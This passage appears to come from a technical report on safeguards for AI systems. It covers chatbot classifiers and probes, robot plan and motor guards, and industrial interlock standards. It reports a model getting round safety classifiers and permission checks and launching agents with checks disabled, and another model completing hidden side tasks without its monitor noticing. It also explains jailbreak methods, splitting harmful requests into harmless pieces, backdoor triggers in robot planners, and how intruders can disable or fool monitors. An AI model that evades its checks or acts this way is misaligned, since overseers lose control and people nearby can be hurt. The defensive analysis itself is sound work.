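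The company also logs the exchange. Software that searches the logs can find patterns invisible in a single conversation, such as the same odd wording coming from fifty accounts. The search happens too late to stop the answer, but the company can close the account or use the example to retrain its classifiers. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests.

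All these checks run on computers owned by the company or its cloud provider, so a user with only input access can't switch them off.

### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the input and another for the output. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples written to fit a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Engineers can change what the classifiers allow by rewriting the rules and retraining them, without changing the main model.

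According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7% and caused the model to refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. Participants in a contest with prizes for breaking the system found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

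In later tests, attackers got past the classifiers by breaking up or disguising harmful content so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. These attacks also made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front, which read everything and passed on about 10% for a closer look. Many false alarms were acceptable at this stage because flagged exchanges were checked again rather than refused.

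In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe instead of a separate model. As the guarded model writes, the probe multiplies each number in the model's internal states by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score, which is high when the text looks harmful. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one stray word doesn't trigger it. The model has to compute its internal states anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion weights, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas even a small separate model with four billion weights needs about eight billion.

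If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>.

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give a combined score of 0.65, so a strong signal from the probe can outweigh a mildly reassuring one from the classifier. Combining the probe and classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

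Anthropic had people attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards.

| Version | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
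|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The savings are large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Nobody found a way to get all eight answers from the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. Contestants also failed to find one for the version that runs a small classifier first, but experts outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

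The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction, from 0.38% in the original paper to 0.05%. The reduction is about a third in the table, which uses a later build of the old design.

### Wider rules, more false alarms

These refusal rates are low partly because the classifiers covered only a few kinds of weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose hacking and biology skills it considered too dangerous to offer without much broader limits. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to train rival models on Claude's answers. When one fired, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

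Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above because a session can contain many requests. Some false alarms were hard to defend. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking "What is protein?" and getting the weaker model, a fault that soon disappeared. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a narrower classifier introduced in August cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, though questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them.

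The broad limits did not prevent every bypass. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone until July 1.

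Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers little, because every weaker model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on routine programming. That percentage doesn't measure protection against new techniques. Still, Anthropic could fix the problem for every user within weeks, which nobody can do for a model that people have already downloaded.

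Its successor, Fable 5.1, has the same two-stage design for hacking requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model calls a jailbreak of these safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

### Monitors that understand less than the model

A classifier that reads all traffic has to use little compute, so it is usually much smaller than the model it guards. The larger model may therefore be able to interpret text that the classifier can't, such as a request in an obscure cipher or perhaps a sufficiently technical answer.

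The same problem arises when one model monitors another. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic ran this test on Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, with the older Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it.

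A probe narrows the gap because it uses the large model's own processing of the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a finding that probes defend better than separate language models against requests in cipher. Another solution is to have the large model judge its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation seems harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

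With Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Since June 2026, it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. One weakness is that the text that tricked the model into answering is still in the conversation when the model assesses it. The assessment also comes after the answer, so it can't block that answer.

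### Harmful work in harmless parts

A more capable monitor doesn't help if the text it checks contains nothing harmful. Someone planning a weapon could divide the work into questions that a student might ask, then combine the answers. Even a perfect classifier would pass each question if it checked only one at a time. Searching the logs helps if all the questions come from one account within a month, but much less if the attacker uses several accounts, takes half a year, or puts some of the questions to another company's model.

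The same weakness affects fine-tuning services, which let customers train a hosted model on their own examples without receiving the weights. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) explains that providers first run classifiers on the examples and reject a dataset if the classifiers flag too much of it. But in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute found that an attacker can assemble a harmful result from examples that are each harmless. The researchers did not think theirs was the most practical attack. Even so, it means that better classification of single examples can't solve the problem.

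*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that companies also consider who is asking. A company would verify a user's credentials, such as a post at a research institute, and sort the model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology. The user would get an answer only if their credentials matched its category. A virologist would face fewer unnecessary refusals. An unverified person gathering information for a weapon piece by piece would be refused every piece in a restricted category, even if it looked harmless by itself, but could still get pieces outside those categories.

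The proposal would sort answers using gradient routing. Each training example can ordinarily adjust weights throughout the network, but gradient routing lets the developer limit chosen examples to adjusting one part of it. If virology texts train only one small module, the model should depend on that module when it writes about virology, and software can monitor the module to categorize answers. The detector would then be as capable as the model because it is part of the model. The design is theoretical, and it depends on the knowledge staying in its module, which is hard to guarantee when virology overlaps so much with ordinary medicine.

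Companies already verify users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model that Anthropic offers as Fable to everyone and as Mythos to organisations it has approved for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Anthropic explains that some activities, such as testing a network by breaking into it, are legitimate or harmful depending on who does them and with what authorisation.

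Verification can also exclude honest people. The access-controls proposal acknowledges that some researchers live where the accepted certificates don't exist, and suggests manual approval for them in the meantime. Verification also makes a verified account worth stealing.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so it raises 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,900). Although it classifies about 99.9% of all requests correctly, only about one alarm in twelve is real, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier would have to flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

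The company's reasonable responses to an alarm depend on this ratio. If it only sends the request to a weaker model, about 1,000 people a day get a slightly worse answer, which may be acceptable. If it closes accounts after one alarm, more than nine in ten of the people it shuts out will have done nothing wrong. If staff spend five minutes reading each flagged conversation, the work takes about 91 hours a day, or eleven or twelve full-time reviewers. At the 1% false-alarm rate of Anthropic's self-assessment, the same traffic would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so it matters that the assessment also ranks conversations by urgency.

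Repeated alarms from one account are more informative than a single alarm, but less so than they would be if false alarms occurred at random. In that case, a user who sent 20 requests a day would get two or more false alarms in a day only about once in 14 years. But a microbiologist may set off several in one morning because all their questions are about microbes. Knowing that the user is a microbiologist makes those alarms much easier to interpret.

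The classifier also misses five of the 100 harmful requests, and an attacker can keep trying. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 14 would get at least one through about half the time. A company therefore needs to count failed attempts per account as well as block them.

### Keeping the monitor out of the attacker's reach

All the red-team results above come from attackers with input access. Against them, a monitor is a second barrier, because the same text has to get past both the model's refusals and the classifier. An attacker with weight possession doesn't face a monitor. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so someone who stole Fable's weights would have the model that Anthropic reserves for approved organisations, without even the safeguards that remain on Mythos.

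The company's engineering makes the most difference when an attacker has host access. If the classifier runs on the same server as the model, an administrator can stop it. A probe is especially exposed because it needs the model's internal states. Even if the probe ran elsewhere, the model's server would have to send it those states, and an attacker who controlled the server could send states from a harmless conversation instead. Self-assessment has the same weakness, since the model's server produces the verdict. These methods make monitoring efficient and capable, so they are a sensible choice against ordinary users, but they are a poor defense against an intruder who can take over the server and tamper with them.

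The AI model itself may also bypass safety constraints. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. Very rarely, it started other agents with those checks disabled. These incidents made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. But an agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to disable a monitor on the same computer.

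A company can put the classifier on a separate machine and make that machine the only route from the model to the user. If the model's server only sent copies to the classifier, an attacker could stop sending them. When all output must pass through the classifier, someone who controls the model's server can change what the model writes but still has to get it past a program they don't control. They could encode the answer to look harmless and decode it afterwards, so the separation protects best when the classifier blocks text it can't interpret.

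Running the monitor on a second machine adds little protection if the same password works on both. Different people, with different credentials, need to administer the monitor's machine, and the model's server should not have permission to change anything on it. Otherwise, an attacker who gains host access to the model also gets safety-engineering access to the monitor.

Someone with access to the monitor can also weaken it without switching it off, by raising its threshold or adding an account to the list of approved users. Signed configuration makes this harder. The company uses a secret key, kept elsewhere, to compute a digital signature from the settings, and the monitor loads only settings whose signature matches. Changing even one digit makes the signature invalid. The monitor also has to check the version number, or an attacker could reload an older, less strict file whose signature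 is still valid. An attacker with full administrator rights on the monitor's machine can still bypass these checks by replacing the program that performs them.

The company also has to decide what happens when the classifier crashes or doesn't reply in time. If the system lets answers through, an attacker can bypass the classifier by overloading it. If the system blocks them, the same attack only interrupts the service, but so does every accidental fault, and customers will complain. The system can reduce this disruption by sending requests to a weaker model when no verdict arrives. Customers then still get an answer, and the attacker doesn't get the stronger model's help.

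## Software guards between a robot's planner and its motors

A chatbot's monitor only has to judge text, whereas a robot's has to judge movements in their surroundings. A guard can sit at several points between the language model and the motors, and it has different information at each.

### From instruction to motor

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to serve an apple. Its language model plans steps such as finding the apple, putting it on the cutting board, grabbing the knife and cutting the apple. Translation software turns each step into calls to the robot's built-in functions. A motion planner then works out a path for each call, and a controller sends the motors a speed or torque, often hundreds of times a second.

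A guard can check the plan before the robot translates it into motor commands. The plan still contains words like "knife" and "hand", so the guard can reject a plan to cut a hand, but the plan contains no speeds or distances. A guard that checks commands just before they reach the motors has exact speeds and distances but usually can't tell a hand from an apple, so a robot may well need both guards.

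Checking the robot's spoken reply cannot replace checking its commands. Huang and colleagues describe a failure in which the model refuses a harmful request in words but still generates the commands that carry it out.

Some newer robots have no written plan to check. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. A guard for such a robot has to check the movements themselves, and do so fast enough to prevent a collision.

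### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans. The robot's designer gives RoboGuard a few general rules in advance. In the tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. An ordinary program can't check a plan against rules this vague, because what counts as hazardous depends on the scene.

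A second language model therefore turns the rules into precise constraints for the current scene. It receives the rules, a description of what the robot can do, and a map listing places, the objects in them and the routes between them. It never receives the user's instructions, so a user can't talk it into anything. If the map shows a hazard in region 2, the model might write

G ¬goto(region_2),

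where G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not". This notation, linear temporal logic, can express what must always, never or eventually happen.

The final check is a conventional program with no language model. It converts the constraints into a state machine and runs the plan through it one step at a time. Suppose the plan is to go to region 1 and then region 2, and the first step leaves the machine in an allowed state but the second does not. RoboGuard then replaces the plan with one that satisfies the constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies them, whatever the planner proposed. Whether the constraints are the right ones depends on the second language model, and the proof does not cover this.

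RoboGuard was tested on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, using OpenAI's GPT-4o both to plan and to write the constraints. The attacks were meant to cause seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. Each attack was tried 210 times, using ten wordings of each behaviour in three simulated environments. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

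| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run on the guarded robot | n/a | 2.5% |
| The same, with a view of the robot's map | n/a | 2.9% |
| The same, with a view of the guard's constraints | n/a | 3.8% |
| The same, with a view of both | n/a | 5.2% |

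RoboPAIR is an automated jailbreaking method. RoboGuard's main reported result, a reduction in unsafe plans to below 3%, excludes the two strongest attacks. One of these succeeded about 11 times in 210, which is still a large improvement. The robot completed all the harmless tasks with the guard running. On a physical Jackal robot, RoboGuard stopped every attack, though the scenes were easier than the hardest simulated ones.

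The failures came from constraints that the second model got wrong or left out. In some scenes, for instance, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Reasoning step by step reduced the success rate of the RoboPAIR attack in the office environments from 12.8% to 4.3%.

RoboGuard also depends on the map. In one test, a jailbroken planner set out to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore and added a constraint only once the robot had found someone. This is sensible, since exploring is harmless, but an attacker who can keep people off the map can disable the protection. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures. Their strongest attacker could read the map but not change it.

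### Barrier and reachability filters

A guard close to the motors has to respond within milliseconds, which is too fast for a large language model, so it relies on physics. A robot that brakes with deceleration *a* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops from speed *v*. If an obstacle is a distance *d* ahead, the highest safe speed is therefore

*v* = √(2*ad*).

With a deceleration of 2 m/s² and an obstacle 1 m away, the robot may go at 2 m/s.

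A control barrier function turns a limit like this into a test for every command. The designer chooses a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is zero or positive whenever the state is safe. Here *h* can be *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. A command *u* satisfies the barrier condition if

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −γ*h*(*x*),

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under that command and γ is a positive number that the designer picks. While there is plenty of room, *h* may fall quickly. As it nears zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

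For a robot heading straight at a stationary obstacle, let *u* be its acceleration. The distance shrinks at rate *v*, and the stopping distance grows at rate *vu*/*a*, so the condition becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

If γ is 2 per second and the obstacle is 1 m away, then at 1 m/s *h* is 0.75 m and the robot may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². At 1.5 m/s it must brake at 0.83 m/s² or more, and at 2 m/s it must brake as hard as it can. If the planner's command meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged; otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest command that does.

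A reachability filter works backwards from the accident. Engineers compute in advance every state from which a collision is unavoidable, and the filter overrides the planner just before the robot enters one. The calculation can allow for the worst that other people might do. If someone 1 m away could walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, they would cover *v*/*a* metres while it braked, so the robot has to satisfy

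*v*²/(2*a*) + *v*/*a* ≤ *d*.

This lowers the permitted speed from 2 m/s to about 1.24 m/s. The difficulty is the amount of computation. With 100 values per variable, a grid for distance and speed has 10,000 points, but a grid for six variables has a trillion. Engineers therefore often apply the method to a simplified model of the robot.

Both filters can give strong guarantees for limits that the designer can write as a formula, but they are of little use for a rule such as "respect privacy". Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboGuard partly because traditional methods of this kind often need precise specifications and a known environment.

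### Simplex

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions but is too complicated to verify. Engineers can verify the simple one, though it might only bring the machine to a safe state. A small decision program monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to safety.

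On a warehouse robot, the complex controller could be the language model and all its motion software, and the simple controller could just brake in a straight line. A decision program that runs every tenth of a second has to check whether the robot could still stop before an obstacle after another tenth of a second under the complex controller. If the obstacle is 1 m away and the robot is moving at a steady 1.8 m/s, it would travel 0.18 m in that time and then need 0.81 m to stop, a total of 0.99 m, so the complex controller stays in control. At 1.9 m/s the total is 1.09 m, so the simple controller takes over.

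A barrier filter adjusts the planner's commands, whereas Simplex discards them. A robot using Simplex loses more time to sudden stops, but its safety is easier to prove. Only the decision program and the simple controller have to be small enough to analyse completely, as Anderson requires.

### When the distance is false

These calculations depend on an accurate distance reading. If an attacker makes the scanner report 4 m when the obstacle is 1 m away, the formula permits a speed of √(2 × 2 × 4), or 4 m/s. At that speed the robot needs 4 m to stop. Even if the scanner recovers at once and the robot brakes as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s, with three quarters of its kinetic energy left.

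Verifying the guard more thoroughly would not have helped, because the proof assumes the measured distance is correct. A second sensor of a different kind would help more. If an ultrasonic sensor still reports 1 m and the guard uses the smaller reading, the limit stays at 2 m/s, and the attacker has to falsify both readings to raise it. However, a falsely low reading from either sensor can then stop the robot unnecessarily.

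### Attacks through the planner

Many published attacks on these robots target the language model. In 2024, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* introduced RoboPAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until the robot's planner complies. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, RoboPAIR took just days to reach a 100% success rate against three systems: Unitree's Go2 robot dog, a Jackal and a simulated self-driving car. The planners of 2024 are long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. The attacks did show that refusals trained into a chatbot could fail when the chatbot controlled a robot.

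An attacker may need to reach only one robot to misdirect a whole team. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, tested teams of robots that coordinate by messaging each other in ordinary language. The attacker talked to only one robot, and in the fastest cases the whole team was following harmful instructions after three rounds. One advantage of a guard that checks each robot's plan is that it can apply the same constraints whether the instruction came from a person or another robot.

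An attacker can also compromise the planner through its training. In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues hid trigger words in the small set of trained parameters that adapts a general language model to a particular robot's work. An attacker could do this by supplying the training data, without touching the main model or the robot. In October 2026, DeGeurin reported in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that a team from Binghamton University had presented MuTRAP and a defence, PROTEA, at the robotics conference IROS.

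On seven language models, a trigger word produced the complete harmful plan between 97% and 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the planners behaved normally in at least 99.4% of cases, so an owner who tested one would probably find nothing wrong. In a demonstration, the researchers gave a robot arm the instruction "serve apple herical", where "herical" was the trigger, and the arm picked up a toy knife and cut a toy hand.

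The main tests had no separate guard running, so they measure how far an attacker can corrupt a planner rather than how well a guard would stop an attack. A filter that limits speed and distance might well allow the attack, because cutting is slow and a kitchen knife has to touch what it cuts. A guard that reads the plan is more likely to catch the attack, since the plan includes the step "cut hand".

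PROTEA is a guard of this kind that uses a language model to judge the plan. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested it on household plans into which they had inserted harmful steps. Some of the harmful plans were hard to spot because no single step looked bad. For example, a robot might pour detergent into a glass, do several harmless things, and then pour the detergent into the coffee maker.

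When the judge read the whole plan at once, its success depended heavily on the model. Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of the harmful plans and Phi-4 only 50.7%. PROTEA instead shows the judge one step at a time, along with an updated record of the relevant objects, such as what a glass contains. This helped Phi-4 and two other weak judges, especially when the harmful steps were far apart.

It made the three better judges worse. The share of alarms that were real fell from 93% to 69% for Grok-3-mini, from 90% to 81% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 96% to 75% for GPT-OSS-120B. Grok-3-mini still caught about as many harmful plans as before. The three models raised false alarms over actions that were merely wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels. In a real home, where harmful plans are rare, false alarms would make up an even larger share of all alarms, and people might ignore them or switch the guard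 off.

Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful steps themselves instead of using plans from a planner infected with MuTRAP. Their results therefore don't show how often PROTEA would stop that attack, though "cut hand" ought to be easier to detect than detergent in a glass.

### Safe actions that nobody authorised

A guard that blocks every dangerous action can still let an attacker misuse the robot. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot ordered to take medicine to Station 101. The robot reads a printed notice that the station is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. It can drive there without hitting anyone or breaking a speed limit, so a safety guard would allow the trip even though the medicine ends up in the wrong place.

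AuthGuard-R adds a second check. Before the robot starts, the operator digitally signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits. The robot may take an action only if the mission permits it and it passes the safety check. If the planner reads the notice and proposes Station 103, the destination stays the same unless the operator signs a new mission.

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorised but physically safe actions, designed to pass a safety check. A safety check alone allowed all 11, while AuthGuard-R blocked them and allowed seven legitimate actions. They then ran 240 attacks on two real planners, 120 on each. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the attacker's instructions in 23 attacks and Qwen2.5 7B in 86. AuthGuard-R blocked all 109 resulting actions.

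The perfect score is not very surprising, because the program compares each action with a list and should block anything outside it, however persuasive the attacker. But it can't correct for errors in the list. In an early run, the mission allowed the robot to return to base but left out the condition that its battery had to be low, so AuthGuard-R accepted an action it should have blocked. It rejected the same action after the researchers added the condition.

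The tests also used no physical robot or simulator. The prototype's core is about 1,800 lines of code, tiny compared with the software it guards. At the rate Williams-King and colleagues cite for professional code, it would still contain 27 to 90 bugs.

### When the attacker controls the robot's computer

Most of the attackers above could influence only the planner's inputs or its training. An attacker with administrator access to the robot's main computer has easier options, because a guard running there is a process the attacker can stop, alter or bypass.

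Chepuri and Srivastava state that their formal guarantees no longer apply if an attacker compromises the authorisation program or the data it trusts, such as the robot's estimated position. They designed AuthGuard-R to fail closed, and warn against controllers that run the planner's raw commands when the authorisation program crashes. Failing closed protects against accidental crashes, but an intruder with administrator rights could install one of those controllers.

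An attacker who controls the main computer can't stop or bypass a guard that runs on a separate processor, provided that only this processor can command the motors. The main computer sends requests to the guard, which passes on only those it allows and brakes if requests stop arriving. The attacker can still send any request. Some later versions of Simplex similarly put the decision program and the simple controller on their own chip so that a crash of the main operating system can't disable them. Certified stop circuits in industrial machines also work independently of the main controller.

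As with a classifier on its own server, the guard must be completely separate from the main computer. Otherwise, an attacker could use a maintenance port on the motor electronics that the main computer can reach, or falsify distance readings that pass through the main computer. Changing a setting can do as much damage as a false distance. If the main computer can raise the deceleration stored in the guard from 2 to 8 m/s², the formula gives a speed limit of √(2 × 8 × 1), which is also 4 m/s. The guard therefore needs its own distance and speed sensors, and the main computer must have no way to change the guard's settings or program.

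A braking limit is easy to move to a separate processor because it needs only a little code and a few sensors. RoboGuard would be much harder to move because it depends on a map of people and objects, which the robot builds from its cameras with a lot of software. Moving only the language model that writes the constraints would leave the map under the attacker's control. Moving the cameras and mapping software as well would give the second processor almost as much code as the first, and probably many of the same flaws.

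AuthGuard-R falls somewhere in between. The operator can sign the mission on another device, so an intruder on the robot can't forge it, and the separate processor can compare the destination with its own estimate of where the robot is. But unless the processor has its own camera or tag reader, it has to rely on the main computer to identify the package. Without either, it could stop a compromised hospital robot from going to the wrong station but couldn't stop it from delivering the wrong medicine to the intended station.

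## Hardware interlocks in machine safety standards

An interlock is a device that prevents or stops a hazardous action unless a set condition holds. For example, the interlock in a microwave oven's door keeps the oven from heating while the door is open, whichever buttons someone presses. Industrial machines use interlocks too, and engineers have detailed standards for building them, rating their reliability and placing them far enough from the danger. Engineers wrote most of these standards to protect against worn parts and careless people, and have only recently begun to add requirements about attackers.

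### From a light beam to a motor

Suppose a robot arm works behind a fence with one opening, where workers hand it parts. A light curtain guards the opening. One of its two posts sends a row of infrared beams to the other. If anything breaks a beam, the arm has to stop. Engineers divide a safety function like this into detection, evaluation and reaction.

The light curtain keeps a voltage on two output wires as long as every beam arrives, and drops both when something breaks a beam. A cut cable or a dead power supply also removes the voltage, so these faults stop the arm just as a person breaking a beam would. An emergency stop button works on the same principle. Pressing it opens two contacts, each in its own circuit.

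A safety relay or a safety PLC then evaluates the signals. A safety relay is a small box with fixed logic that keeps its outputs on only while both inputs are live. A safety PLC is a programmable industrial computer with redundant circuits, certified to run safety functions. It can handle many sensors and more complicated rules, such as ignoring the curtain for a few seconds while a conveyor carries a pallet through it. Anyone who can reprogram it can change those rules.

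Two contactors, which are heavy electromagnetic switches in the motor's power supply, stop the motor. Each has a coil that holds its contacts closed against a spring. When the relay or PLC cuts the current to the coils, the springs open both contactors and the motor loses power. The contactors are wired in series, so either can stop the motor if the other's contacts have welded shut. Each also has an auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that shows whether the contactor opened. If it didn't, the PLC prevents the machine from restarting.

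The computer that plans the arm's movements has no part in this chain. An attacker with host access can send the arm any command, but the motors can't carry it out without current. In Anderson's terms, the interlock is always invoked, because all motor current passes through the contactors. A version built from relays is also small enough to check completely. The interlock's tamper resistance depends on who can open the electrical cabinet or change the PLC's program.

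### Three ways to stop

EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In a category 0 stop, the contactors cut the power at once, and the machine coasts to a halt or a mechanical brake stops it. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine under power, and the contactors open once it has stopped. In a category 2 stop, the motors brake the machine and then stay powered to hold it in position.

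The usual safe state for a machine is to have its power off, because nothing has to keep working to maintain that state. A motor without current stays still even if every computer in the factory crashes or comes under an intruder's control. Springs close a robot arm's brakes and electricity opens them, so the arm doesn't sag when the power goes off. The European Union's machinery safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires by default that once a machine has stopped normally, its control system cut the energy to the parts that move it. If a manufacturer needs a stop that leaves the energy on, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill.

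A category 0 stop isn't always the safest choice. A heavy saw blade may coast for many seconds after losing power, whereas its motor could have stopped it in two seconds. But a category 1 stop relies on the motor's electronic drive during braking, and an attacker who controls an ordinary drive could speed the blade up instead. A timer in the safety PLC limits how long this can last by opening the contactors after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop has no such cut-off, so it needs a separate safety function to detect movement and remove the power if a fault or an intruder restarts the machine.

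For some machines, losing power is itself dangerous. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load, and a walking robot falls over.

### How ISO 13849-1 rates a safety function

ISO 13849-1, from the International Organization for Standardization, gives engineers a method for judging how reliable a safety function is. They first decide how reliable it needs to be, based on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it. They then use four properties of the design to work out how reliable it is.

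The first property is the category, which describes the system's structure and is unrelated to the stop categories. Category B is a single channel of ordinary parts, and category 1 is a single channel of well-tried parts. Category 2 adds a periodic test. In category 3, one fault must not disable the function, so the system normally needs two channels. In category 4, the system must also detect the fault by the next time someone needs the function, or keep working if undetected faults build up.

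The next is the mean time to dangerous failure, MTTF<sub>D</sub>. For a part that wears with use, engineers start from *B*<sub>10D</sub>, the number of operations after which a tenth of such parts have failed dangerously. If the part operates *n* times a year,

MTTF<sub>D</sub> = *B*<sub>10D</sub> / (0.1 *n*).

Suppose a contactor has a *B*<sub>10D</sub> of 1,000,000 and switches 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year. Its MTTF<sub>D</sub> is about 1,370 years, which is longer than any contactor lasts. The figure means that among 1,370 such contactors, all within their service life, about one a year would fail dangerously.

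Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. The auxiliary contacts raise it for the contactors because they reveal that one has welded before the other fails too. Comparing the signals on the two wires from a button raises it for detection, because if they differ, one wire has failed.

The last property is resistance to common-cause failure, in which one event disables both channels. Redundancy helps little without it. Suppose each of two contactors fails dangerously once in ten million hours, and the PLC tests both every day. If the failures are independent, both will almost never fail between the same two tests. But if a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, such as a voltage surge, both fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is tens of thousands of times as often. ISO 13849-1 addresses this with a 100-point checklist,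 on which a redundant design must score at least 65. Separate cabling and overvoltage protection both earn points. In the 2015 edition, building the channels on different principles earns 20, so two identical channels can still pass.

From these properties engineers calculate PFH<sub>D</sub>, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which places the function at one of five performance levels.

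| Performance level | PFH<sub>D</sub> | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,140 years |

### A chain that fails once in 15,500 years

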